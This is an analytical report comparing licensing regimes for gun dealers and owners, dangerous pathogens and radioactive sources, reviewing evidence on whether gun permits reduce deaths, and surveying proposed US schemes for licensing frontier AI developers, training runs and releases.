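The ATF changed the zero-tolerance rules in August 2024, and revocations then became slightly less frequent, according to The Trace (2025). The Trump administration repealed the policy on April 7, 2025, according to *Yet Another Biden ATF Policy Falls* in the National Rifle Association's magazine, America's 1st Freedom. The figures for 2025 therefore include months before and after the repeal. ProPublica, which counts completed revocations by calendar year, found fewer than 50 a year from 2019 to 2021, 181 in 2023, 183 in 2024, and a fall of 69 per cent in 2025.

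The ATF replaced some revocations with warnings. It recommended 214 warning conferences in the 2024 fiscal year (ATF, *Fact Sheet*, 2025) and 547 in the 2025 fiscal year (ATF, *Fact Sheet* for 2025). The 2025 figure was 6.5 per cent of inspections, close to the 5 per cent rate between 2010 and early 2022, so the ATF has largely returned to its earlier use of warning conferences.

Dealers complained that zero tolerance punished honest mistakes. When the ATF (2025) issued its new policy in May 2025, its acting director said the old one had penalised some dealers for forgetting to put their licence number on forms. The new policy has no presumption of revocation, and investigators must consider the dealer's intent, record and risk to the public. A retired ATF agent told ProPublica that friction between the agency and dealers could make dealers less likely to report suspicious buyers.

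These are reasonable objections to revoking licences for paperwork errors, but they are much weaker when a dealer keeps selling to barred buyers after a warning. Before 2021, the ATF let many such dealers keep their licences.

The administration also invited dealers who had lost their licences to reapply. ProPublica describes Chambered Group, a shop near Phoenix whose licence the ATF revoked in 2023 after four inspections in five years. A federal judge refused to block the revocation, finding that the business had repeatedly broken the same rules. In July 2025, after the change in policy, the ATF licensed a company with almost the same name and one of the same owners.

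### The shotgun returned in Plymouth

Jake Davison, a 22-year-old from Plymouth in south-west England, had held a shotgun certificate since 2018. In September 2020 he assaulted two teenagers in a park. Devon and Cornwall Police put him on a scheme that let him avoid prosecution, and someone working on the scheme raised concerns about his gun. The police took the shotgun and certificate in December, reviewed the case and returned both on July 9, 2021. On August 12 he used the gun to kill five people, including his mother and a three-year-old girl, and then himself.

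In February 2023 the inquest jury found that serious failures by the force had contributed to the deaths. It described a "seriously unsafe culture" in the licensing unit, which tended to grant certificates and to return them after a review. It also criticised the unit's managers and the lack of proper training for staff who made these decisions.

The police already had the gun and the evidence they needed. The law did not force them to return the gun, because they could have revoked the certificate and defended their decision in court. More power to seize guns would not have helped, since the problem was how staff judged the risk.

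Within days of the shooting, the government asked every police force to review its licensing practices. New statutory guidance, which took effect in November 2021, required police to obtain medical information about every applicant and to check applicants' social media where appropriate. In August 2025 the government began requiring two referees for a shotgun certificate instead of one. These changes give police more information, but Davison's case shows that forces also need staff who will act on it.

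### What happens to the dangerous items

When a licence ends, someone still has the guns, bacteria or radioactive metal. A pathogen laboratory giving up its registration must first prove that it has destroyed its select agents or transferred them to another registered laboratory. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 organisations withdrew in this way, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. A suspended laboratory can usually keep its stock in secure storage, which avoids the risk of shipping it. If the programme revokes a registration, it tells the laboratory what to do with the material.

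Radioactive sources are harder to dispose of, because nobody can destroy them and few sites accept the strongest ones. Under NRC rules, an expired licence continues to cover possession of the material until the commission formally ends it. The holder must stop ordinary work but still has to guard the material and clean up the site. Without this rule, a company could escape its safety duties by letting its licence run out.

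Control over American gun dealers' stock is weaker. For years a dealer who lost a licence could move the shop's guns into a personal collection and sell them without background checks. In April 2024 the ATF issued a rule that gave former dealers 30 days to sell their stock to another licensed business or transfer it to someone who had been responsible for the business. If that person then sold the guns, the ATF could presume they were dealing without a licence. A federal court in Texas blocked the rule for some of its challengers, and in April 2025 the Trump administration announced a review.

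A dealer who closes must also send his records to the ATF, which needs them to trace guns. In December 2019 an ATF investigator trying to trace a gun found that the dealer's landlord had evicted him and that the records were gone. More than six months later, the investigator still had not found the dealer, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. The ATF sent the final revocation notice in November 2020, when it could do little to recover the records.

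When British police revoke a gun owner's certificate, they can require the owner to hand over the guns immediately. If the owner does not appeal, the owner and the police can agree what to do with the guns, such as selling them to a dealer. If they cannot agree, the police decide, though the owner can challenge that decision in court.

### Licences that expire

A fixed-term licence ends unless the holder renews it, whereas an authority has to act to end an open-ended one. Pathogen registrations and American gun dealers' licences normally last three years, and British gun certificates last five. British nuclear site licences have no end date, but operators must carry out a major safety review about every ten years. New Jersey's identification card for gun buyers also had no end date until a 2022 law limited new cards to ten years.

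Regulators check a licence holder again before renewing an expired licence, but the check is not always thorough. Pathogen laboratories get a full inspection before renewal. For gun businesses, the ATF searches the criminal records of the people in charge but does not ordinarily visit, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. A dealer inspected every nine years would renew about three times between visits. To refuse renewal because of past breaches, the ATF must still show that the breaches were willful, so waiting for the licence to expire does not make its case easier.

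Most of these licences remain valid past their expiry date if the holder has applied for renewal in time. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a federal licence for continuing work stays in force until the agency decides on the renewal. In Britain, a gun certificate runs for up to eight extra weeks if the owner applied at least eight weeks before it expired. These rules keep holders from becoming offenders just because the authority is slow. But they also let a risky holder keep a licence longer when there is a backlog, so the authority still needs a power to suspend or revoke it.

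### Whether large holders escape revocation

Regulators have stopped work at large and important holders, although critics of licensing sometimes argue that they will not dare to. The CDC stopped select-agent work at a large public university and at the Army's main infectious-disease laboratory. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant did not restart until 1989. The regulators accepted long and expensive interruptions in all three cases, but the holders eventually went back to work, which gives the critics some support.

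Small holders rarely lose their licences either. The ATF selects about 100 high-risk dealers a year for inspection, partly based on how many crime guns it has traced to them, so they probably include many large sellers. Between 2018 and 2021 it inspected 362 of them and recommended revocation for four. Of the high-risk inspections that led to a report, warning or revocation, 1.5 per cent led to revocation, compared with 1.6 per cent for all dealers between 2010 and early 2022. Four cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they give no sign that the ATF was easier on these dealers than on others.

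Large holders may do better because they have more money, even without favouritism from regulators. A university or the Army can pay for new equipment, training and months of idle laboratories, while a small firm might close for good after the same suspension. Regulators also have less reason to revoke a licence if the holder can afford to fix the problem. None of these three holders refused to make changes, so their cases don't show how regulators would treat a large holder that did.

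## Measuring whether licensing reduces harm, and what it costs

Regulators can count their refusals, inspections and revocations, but these counts do not show whether licensing saves lives. To find out, researchers have to estimate how many people would have died without licensing. They can attempt this for guns, because guns kill more than 40,000 Americans a year and state laws differ. Attacks with pathogens or radioactive sources are too rare for the same approach.

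No attack with a pathogen on the select-agent list has killed anyone in the United States since 2001, and laboratories have needed permission to hold these pathogens since 2003. This record is weak evidence that licensing prevents attacks. Suppose that without licensing there would be one deadly attack every 20 years on average. If attacks happen at random at a rate of *λ* a year, the chance of none in *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*), which is about 32 per cent for the 23 years from 2003 to 2026. If licensing halved the rate, the chance would be 56 per cent, only 1.8 times as high. Even if licensing had no effect, there would be a 5 per cent chance of going 60 years without an attack.

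Gun deaths are common enough that chance is a smaller worry. The harder problem is separating the effect of licensing from the effects of other factors, such as drug markets, policing and the economy.

### Estimating what would have happened

The best-known studies of gun licences deal with this problem by the synthetic control method. Researchers take a state that changed its law and look for a weighted mix of other states that had the same death rates in the years before the change. They then use the mix to estimate what would have happened in the first state without the change. If *R₁*, *R₂* and so on are the rates in the other states in a given year, the synthetic rate is

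*w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₃R₃ + …*

where no weight *w* is negative and the weights add up to 1. A computer picks the weights that best reproduce the earlier years, usually taking account of things like poverty and population density as well. The weights then stay fixed. The table shows an invented example, with gun homicides per 100,000 people.

| Year | State A | State B | Mix (75% A, 25% B) | State with the new law |
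|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before | 4.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| One year before | 4.4 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| After the law | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.4 |

The mix matches the state exactly before the law. Afterwards, the state's rate is 1.1, or 20 per cent, lower than the mix's, and the researchers would report this difference as the estimated effect.

The estimate is reliable only if the comparison closely matches the state in the years before the law. Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, reviewed 17 studies that used the method and found that several had matched those years poorly, mainly because death rates varied too much from year to year. The method also cannot work for a place with more gun deaths than every possible comparison, because an average cannot exceed its highest component. Even a perfect match cannot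 separate the law's effect from the effect of something else that happens in the state at the same time.

To judge whether chance could explain a gap, researchers usually run a placebo test. They repeat the calculation for each of the other states, as if it had changed its law in the same year. If many of these states show gaps as large as the real one, the gap is weak evidence that the law had an effect. The test is crude because, with 39 comparison states, the strongest possible result is that the state that changed its law has the largest gap of the 40, which would happen by luck one time in 40.

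### Connecticut and Missouri

In October 1995 Connecticut began requiring handgun buyers to get a permit, which meant applying in person and completing a safety course. *Association between Connecticut's permit-to-purchase handgun law and homicides* (Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues, 2015) used data from 1984 to 2005 to compare the state with a synthetic Connecticut, a weighted combination of other states. It estimated that gun homicides were 40 per cent lower over the law's first ten years than they would have been without it. According to WTVR (2015), a Virginia television station, the synthetic state had 740 gun murders and the real one 444.

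The researchers found no fall in non-gun homicides. This is a useful check, because a stronger economy or better policing should have reduced both gun and non-gun homicides. A simpler comparison that gave the other states equal weight showed a smaller fall in gun homicides.

Missouri did the opposite in August 2007, when it repealed a handgun permit law that dated from the 1920s. *Effects of the Repeal of Missouri's Handgun Purchaser Licensing Law on Homicides* (Webster, Crifasi and Vernick, 2014) used a statistical model of all the states, rather than a synthetic state, and adjusted for changes in poverty, unemployment, imprisonment and police numbers. The estimated increase in gun homicides was 23 per cent, based on death certificates up to 2010, again with no change in other homicides. The estimated increase in murders of every kind was 16 per cent, based on police data up to 2012. The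 two estimates amount to between 55 and 63 extra deaths a year.

McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues studied both states again in *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide* (2020), using data from 1985 to 2017. Connecticut's estimated fall in gun homicides shrank to 28 per cent, while Missouri's estimated rise grew to 47 per cent. Homicides without guns also rose in Missouri this time, by about 18 per cent. Ending a handgun permit would not explain that, so some of the rise in gun homicides probably had another cause. The longer period includes a surge of killings in St Louis and Kansas City that began several years after the repeal.

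McCourt's team estimated that gun suicides also fell by about a third in Connecticut and rose by 24 per cent in Missouri. An earlier study by Crifasi and others, covering 1981 to 2012, found smaller changes: a 15 per cent fall in Connecticut and a 16 per cent rise in Missouri. Degli Esposti and colleagues report that Crifasi's team also tried a second method, which projects each state's own earlier trend forward, and confirmed the result for Connecticut but not for Missouri.

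Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws With Adolescent and Young Adult Suicides by Firearms*, found that gun suicides among Missourians aged 19 to 24 were 22 per cent higher after the repeal than in the synthetic state. However, the rate of suicides without guns in this age group had already moved above the synthetic rate in 2006, the year before the repeal, so something else may also have been pushing up suicides.

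Most people survive being shot in an assault, so counting only deaths misses many victims. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* (Doucette and colleagues, 2024) used estimates of hospital admissions for gun injuries between 2000 and 2016. Admissions rose by 36 per cent after Missouri's repeal and fell by 32 per cent after Maryland adopted a licence in 2013. Michigan, which stopped requiring a licence for purchases from dealers but kept it for private sales, showed no clear change. The data did not separate assaults from suicide attempts and accidents. Since nearly 90 per cent of people who attempt suicide with a gun die, Doucette and colleagues expected most admissions to involve other kinds of shooting.

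| Change in the law | Study | Data | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut adopts a licence, 1995 | Rudolph and colleagues | 1984–2005 | Gun homicides down 40% |
| Connecticut adopts a licence, 1995 | McCourt and colleagues | 1985–2017 | Gun homicides down 28%, gun suicides down 33% |
| Missouri repeals its licence, 2007 | Webster and colleagues | Up to 2010 | Gun homicides up 23% |
| Missouri repeals its licence, 2007 | McCourt and colleagues | 1985–2017 | Gun homicides up 47%, gun suicides up 24% |
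| Missouri repeals its licence, 2007 | Bhatt and colleagues | 1999–2018 | Gun suicides at ages 19–24 up 22% |
| Missouri repeals its licence, 2007 | Doucette and colleagues | 2000–2016 | Gun-injury admissions up 36% |
| Maryland adopts a licence, 2013 | Doucette and colleagues | 2000–2016 | Gun-injury admissions down 32% |

Every estimate in the table is in the direction we would expect if licences save lives. But the seven rows cover only three changes of law, so they are not seven independent tests. The studies also share researchers. Three of the four people who wrote the first Connecticut study worked on the 2020 re-estimate.

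### The critics of the Connecticut study

The gun industry's trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), attacked the study within weeks. NSSF's *Weak Bloomberg Study Draws Unfounded Conclusions* (2015) called it "wildly implausible" that one modest law had cut gun homicides by 40 per cent. Daniel Webster, who led the research, told reporters that he had expected a reduction, but that 40 per cent was "probably a little higher than I would have guessed". He still thought there was strong evidence that the policy saved lives.

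NSSF's best objection was that the study ended in 2005, after four years of unusually low gun homicide rates. Over the next eight years the average rate was 41 per cent higher than in those four. That does not prove the law had stopped working, because its effect is measured against the synthetic state, not against Connecticut's own best years. But the choice of dates probably made the law look more effective, since the estimated effect fell from 40 to 28 per cent when the researchers extended the data to 2017.

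The comparison states are a bigger weakness. Rhode Island made up nearly three-quarters of synthetic Connecticut, and NSSF pointed out that Rhode Island's gun homicide rate had risen while rates elsewhere fell. State A has the same weight in the invented example above. If its rate had stayed at 4.4 after the law instead of rising to 5.0, the estimated effect would drop from 20 per cent to 13 per cent. A few years of unusually high homicide rates in one small state can therefore account for a substantial part of a large estimated effect.

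NSSF also complained that the researchers had left out Massachusetts, New York and New Jersey, which resemble Connecticut more than Nevada or California does. This complaint is less convincing, because those three states already had permit laws and so couldn't show what happens without one. Degli Esposti and colleagues regard such exclusions as good practice.

In a blog post, statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) agreed with another critic that Connecticut's ties to New York City, where crime was falling dramatically, might explain part of the decline. He also thought the estimated effect was too high. According to RealClearPolicy's *Did a Connecticut Gun Law Work?* (2015), the 1995 measures also raised the minimum age for buying a handgun to 21, and the study cannot show how much of any benefit came from that change. A good test, suggested by NSSF, would be to look at arrests of people aged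 18 to 20, among whom the effect should have been especially strong.

The researchers' main argument against such explanations was that homicides without guns had not fallen. NSSF replied that gun homicides always fluctuate more than other homicides, whatever the law. If so, a general fall in violence could show up mostly in gun deaths. That weakens the researchers' argument, though a general fall should still have reduced other homicides at least a little.

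John Lott, an economist who opposes most gun control, objected that the study covered only one of the ten states with similar laws. He suggested that homicides could have risen in eight of the ten. Gelman called this ridiculous, since nobody had given a reason to expect a law that was associated with fewer deaths in one state to cause more in most of the others. But Lott was right that one state is a small sample. Studying more states is difficult partly because death-certificate data from before 1980 were harder to get, which rules out a similar study of many older laws.

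### Looking beyond two states

*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (2024) followed all the states from 1976 to 2022 and compared each with its own past. It found that gun homicide rates were 18 per cent lower with a permit law. It cautions that the cause might run the other way, because states where gun homicide is already falling may be more likely to pass such laws. An effect of 18 per cent is easier to believe than one of 40 per cent, and would still be substantial.

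A permit law may also affect nearby states, because guns cross state lines. Liu, Siegel and Sen (2022), in *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States*, found fewer gun deaths from 2000 to 2019 in states neighboring those that required a permit for all firearms. If Connecticut's law also reduced deaths in Rhode Island, it would have lowered deaths in the synthetic state as well as the real one, and the Connecticut study would have underestimated the law's effect. This bias would run in the opposite direction from the one NSSF described, and nobody knows which is larger.

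Permits look more effective than laws that only extend background checks to private sales. McCourt and colleagues found no consistent effect of these laws in Maryland and Pennsylvania. Other synthetic control studies found none in California, or after Indiana and Tennessee repealed their laws in 1998. Poor compliance is a likely reason. Gun owners in Washington State held an "I will not comply" rally when their law passed in 2014, and many county law enforcement officials in Colorado said they would not enforce theirs.

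A permit is harder to avoid, at least in a shop, because the dealer must see it before selling. It may particularly deter straw buyers, who buy guns for people who could not pass a check, since they would have to apply to the authorities in their own name. Evidence from Missouri fits this explanation. Webster's team reported that after the repeal, the share of crime guns that police there recovered unusually soon after sale roughly doubled. Guns recovered that quickly often came through a straw buyer or a trafficker.

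Over several decades, most states weakened another kind of gun licence by moving to shall-issue rules for carrying concealed handguns, which provides a further test. A synthetic control study of 33 of these states estimated that violent crime was 13 to 15 per cent higher ten years after the change, but found no clear effect on homicide. Degli Esposti and colleagues report that critics who reran the analysis found that violent crime fell more often than it rose. A review of many studies is the best protection against cherry-picking.

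The research organisation RAND has reviewed the American evidence since 2016. Its fifth and final scheduled edition, announced in January, covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first (RAND, 2026). RAND reported "increased confidence" that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce both gun homicides and homicides overall. However, *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that RAND still rates this evidence as only "limited". That rating ranks below "moderate" and "supportive", and roughly means that at least one sound study has found an effect and no equally good study has found the opposite.

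| Policy | Outcome | RAND's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Permit to purchase | Fewer gun homicides and fewer homicides overall | Limited |
| Permit to purchase | Fewer mass shootings | Limited |
| Background checks by dealers | Fewer gun homicides | Moderate |
| Waiting periods | Fewer gun suicides and fewer homicides overall | Moderate |
| Safe-storage laws | Fewer gun suicides among the young | Supportive |
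| Shall-issue carry permits | More homicides and violent crime | Supportive |

RAND upgraded the rating for mass shootings in its 2024 edition, according to The Trace (2024). Mass shootings are rare enough to raise some of the same difficulties as anthrax attacks, so this result deserves less confidence than the one for homicide.

RAND's ratings measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. A permit requirement could save more lives than a waiting period and still get a lower rating because fewer states have changed their permit laws. RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science* says that a lack of good evidence for a policy does not mean the policy has no effect. It attributes this lack of evidence partly to the federal government's reluctance, over three decades, to pay for research on guns.

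RAND's caution seems more justified than the view of Degli Esposti's team, which calls the evidence for purchase licences "compelling". The studies agree with each other, but they rely heavily on Connecticut and Missouri, and a new law in a third state might work less well.

### Lost vials and stolen sources

For pathogens and radioactive sources, the closest measure of outcomes is the number of accidents, losses and thefts that holders report. Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012), in *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States*, examined the 727 reports that the CDC received between 2004 and 2010. The CDC confirmed no thefts and one loss, of a package in transit. Eleven laboratory workers were infected, and none of them died or infected anyone else. If about 10,000 people had access to select agents each year, that is roughly one infection a year for every 6,000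 people with access.

These figures are reassuring about the laboratories that reported, but they cannot show that licensing made those laboratories safe, because nobody had to send such reports before the rules took effect and there is no earlier figure for comparison. The number of reports also rose steeply over the period as laboratories learned what the CDC expected, so the increase could reflect more honest reporting rather than more accidents, or the reverse.

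A laboratory can't report an accident it hasn't noticed, so Dugway's shipments of live anthrax were missing from the figures until they were discovered in 2015. The report of zero thefts has the same limitation, because counting vials doesn't reveal the theft of a trace amount. Official figures therefore give a minimum number of incidents.

Incidents involving radioactive material are easier to count. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a database of cases in which nuclear or other radioactive material was lost, stolen or otherwise outside regulators' control. Countries reported 4,390 incidents between 1993 and 2024. The agency considered 353 of these, or 8 per cent, to be connected or likely to be connected with trafficking or malicious use. Reporting is voluntary, so the total depends partly on which countries choose to report.

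Even a real theft may be weak evidence of the danger of an attack. In December 2013 thieves in Mexico stole a lorry carrying a powerful cobalt-60 source from a hospital to a waste store. The police found the source two days later in a field, outside its protective container. The thieves apparently wanted the lorry and did not know what was in it, but any database of incidents would count the theft as a security failure.

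Licensing makes it more likely that somebody will look for a missing radioactive source. In January 2023 a capsule of caesium-137 smaller than a fingernail fell off a lorry in Western Australia, somewhere along a 1,400-kilometre route from a mine to Perth. Workers discovered the loss on January 25, when they opened the package about two weeks after it had left the mine. They told the authorities, who searched the road with radiation detectors and found the capsule on February 1. If no identified holder had been required to account for the capsule, it could have lain by the road until someone picked it up. Even so, an earlier check of the package could have revealed the loss sooner.

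### How far the handgun findings apply

Across the three regimes, only the studies of handgun purchase permits provide direct evidence that licensing reduces deaths. They are of little use for judging licences for pathogens or caesium, because handgun permits probably work in ways that have no counterpart in a laboratory.

One is delay. Many suicides and some killings are impulsive, and a person who has to wait weeks for a permit may never carry out the act. RAND's moderate rating of the evidence on waiting periods supports this. But someone planning to spread anthrax would probably prepare for months or years, so a few more weeks would make little difference.

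The other is the effect on a large market. Gun permits apply to many buyers, so a law that keeps guns from even a small share of them can prevent dozens of deaths a year. The select-agent rules cover fewer than 10,000 people, nearly all of them professionals. These rules aim to stop one or two disastrous events, and an average reduction in ordinary violence doesn't show whether a scheme can do that. The most dangerous person might also be an approved insider, as Bruce Ivins probably was.

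Even for guns, the effect of licensing is hard to isolate. Australia's 1996 agreement combined licensing and registration with a ban on many semi-automatic weapons and a buyback of about 650,000 guns. Degli Esposti and colleagues compared Australia with a mix drawn from 28 other countries and found a fall in homicides but no significant fall in suicides. Their study could not separate the effect of licensing from that of the buyback. The suicide result also differs from the findings for Connecticut, so a policy may work differently in different places.

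The evidence supports more modest claims about licensing as a whole. The American pathogen programme and the NRC's tracking system show that a government can identify holders, get them to report problems and stop work that becomes dangerous. GAO's undercover purchases show that these benefits disappear if sellers do not verify licences. None of this evidence measures how many attacks licensing prevents, so the case for licensing pathogens and radioactive sources rests mainly on reasoning about who might misuse them and how bad the results would be.

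### What holders and applicants pay

The simplest cost is the fee. In February 2025 the British government raised the charge for a new firearm certificate from £88 to £198, so that owners would cover the full cost of the police's work. New Jersey charges $25 for each handgun permit, after decades at $2. American law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. Higher fees pay for better checks, but they make lawful ownership unaffordable for some people, which is one reason the Supreme Court warned against very high fees for carry permits.

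Delay can harm applicants much more than the fee does. Carol Bowne of Berlin Township, New Jersey, had a restraining order against a former boyfriend when she applied for a handgun permit on April 21, 2015. The police had still not decided on June 3, after the state's 30-day limit, when he stabbed her to death outside her home. Nobody can know whether a gun would have saved her, and the evidence on waiting periods suggests that delay prevents more deaths than it causes. But the delay beyond the 30-day limit had no safety purpose. A licensing office can reduce this harm by handling urgent cases first.

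Suppose a state the size of Connecticut issues 30,000 handgun licences a year, and each costs the applicant and the police together $300 in fees, time and training, for a total of $9 million a year. The first Connecticut study implied about 30 fewer gun homicides a year, which would put the cost at $300,000 per life saved. If the true effect were only a tenth as large, the cost would be $3 million. The US Department of Transportation values a life saved at around $13 million when it assesses safety rules, so licensing would pass its test even at the higher cost. The calculation leaves out the value people place on buying a gun without asking permission, which is what much of the political argument is about.

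Pathogen rules also burden research that could save lives. Some scientists gave up dangerous organisms before the law required anything of them. In October 2001, as the anthrax letters were arriving, Iowa State University destroyed anthrax strains its staff had collected over some seventy years, because it did not want to pay for guards. Microbiologists later regretted the loss, since old strains can help investigators trace a new sample.

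The most careful study of the effect on research is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (Dias and colleagues, 2010). It traced publications on anthrax and Ebola virus before and after the new laws, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium not on the list, for comparison. The number of anthrax and Ebola papers rose after the laws, which suggests that the rules did not drive scientists away. More researchers entered the field, more organisations worked together, and research did not become concentrated in a few large institutions.

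The study did find two signs of harm. Authors left the field faster than before, but those who studied *Klebsiella* did not. Each paper on anthrax or Ebola also took two to five times as much federal money as before 2002.

The rules probably caused only part of that increase. Congress sharply increased biodefence funding after the anthrax letters, and a sudden rise in funding tends to pay for new buildings and less promising projects as well as good ones. The extra money could also explain why output grew despite the rules. The study therefore shows that research didn't collapse, but we can't tell from it how many more papers scientists would have produced with the same money and lighter controls.

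Whether these costs are worth paying depends on the size of the disaster the rules might prevent. Suppose the pathogen rules cost the country $100 million a year, including lost research. The anthrax letters caused more than $1 billion in damage, according to the FBI. If the rules prevented only attacks of that size, they would have to lower the yearly chance of one by 10 percentage points to justify their cost, which is hard to believe when the country has had one such attack in decades. If they might instead prevent a release that starts an epidemic costing $1 trillion, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points a year would be enough. We cannot tell from the past twenty years of records whether licensing achieves a reduction that small.

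## What an AI licence would cover: the main proposals

A licence for a gun or a caesium source covers an object kept in a known place, whereas an AI model is a set of files that its developer can copy or put online in minutes. The designers of an AI licence must therefore choose when in the model's life to require permission. A government could license the company that builds the model, the training run, the release, or the people who use a dangerous capability. By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed versions of the first three, but no American statute required a licence for any of them. Meanwhile, AI companies had started vetting some users themselves.

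### Four things to license

| Object of the licence | Usual trigger | What the applicant must show | Who decides | What the authority can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Its size, or its plan to build advanced models | Good security, staff and procedures | A government agency | All the company's advanced work |
| Training run | The planned amount of computation | A safety plan and a forecast of what the model will be able to do | A government agency | The run, before the model exists |
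| Release | A finished model above a threshold | Test results | An agency or an approved tester | The release, or continued access |
| User | A request for a dangerous capability | Identity and a legitimate purpose | For now, the AI company | That user's access |

A company licence resembles a gun dealer's licence. It suits an industry with few firms because the agency can get to know each one, but a well-run company can still build a dangerous model.

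A training licence takes effect earliest. If the agency refuses, there is no model for anyone to steal or misuse. However, the applicant has no test results at that stage, so the agency has to base its decision on a forecast.

A release licence lets testers examine the finished model, but by then the company's own staff may have used it for months, and a thief may have copied it. Release is also hard to reverse if the company publishes the model's files, because an authority can order a company to shut down an online service but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

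### The first proposals

In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. But in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, developed the idea further in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023). They wanted safety standards, a register of developers and an authority to enforce the rules. As a stronger measure, they suggested requiring a government licence to release a new frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. They thought only the riskiest AI work would justify a licence.

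Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the subcommittee Altman had addressed, published a framework that September. Under it, an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents. The framework was a short outline with no compute threshold, so it was unclear how many companies would need a licence.

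Two proposals in 2024 covered several stages of AI development. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* proposed that developers of the largest AI projects should need one approval before large-scale training and another before release, with monitoring afterwards. Salvador based the system on the American regulators of medicines and aircraft. In *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI, a British campaign group, proposed separate licences for training a model above a compute threshold, running a large data centre, and building new applications on an approved model. Licensing data centres would give the authority a second place to look for unlicensed training, much as a pathogen regulator can check both the sender and the recipient of a shipment.

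Late in 2024 a bipartisan group of U.S. senators introduced a bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, which would have created the office within the Department of Commerce. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

### Permits and a permanent ban

The most restrictive bill before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, and then require that department's approval for advanced models.

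*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is very wide because a system would only have to equal humans, and only in many areas rather than all. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* describes a narrower test, a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". The difference matters because no permit would be available for a system that met the definition.

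The sponsors' summary mentions rules and "model review processes" but not permits. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, a company would need authorisation to develop or distribute an advanced model, and separate approval before releasing each model. The department could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it.

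*Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the head of the department would decide what counts as "advanced" and could change the threshold as the technology developed. Applicants would have to give the department full access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. This is a may-issue system in one important respect, because an official would control both the definition and the permit.

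Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Wilkins adds that employees could face ten-year bans from the industry. Companies could lose their authorisation and, according to Tom's Guide, forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with a violation.

### Licensing the assessors

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the government license the organisations that assess AI developers, but not the developers themselves. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, put forward the bill in July 2026. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, also included these "independent verification organizations".

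The duties depend on the company's size. Both money tests count the previous 36 months and include the company's affiliates.

| Class of developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Register; publish a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit |
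| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed assessor for continuing review |

The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while the assessor judges whether the framework is good enough. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit every year. Only the very large developers would have to undergo the assessor's review.

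The assessor must report at least every six months. The company then has 14 days to say how it will address any problems, and the assessor has another seven days to say whether it thinks the response is adequate. If new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the assessor must report this within a week.

Under the FRONTIER Act's test, risk controls are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits but had a 5 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass. A more useful model could therefore carry a greater risk. Aircraft regulators instead set a fixed limit, however popular the aircraft is. A failure that would destroy an airliner must be extremely improbable, which in practice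 means about one in a billion per flight hour.

An unfavourable opinion does not by itself prevent a release. The bill lets a developer release a new model and publish its report on the same day, without waiting for an assessor. The department could write regulations requiring corrective action in some circumstances, so the scheme might become stricter in practice.

The bill also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement each year, and bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without one. This is a registration rather than a licence, because the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the provision gives the department no power to reject a complete one. The penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is trivial for the companies covered, which must have spent at least $1 billion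 on AI.

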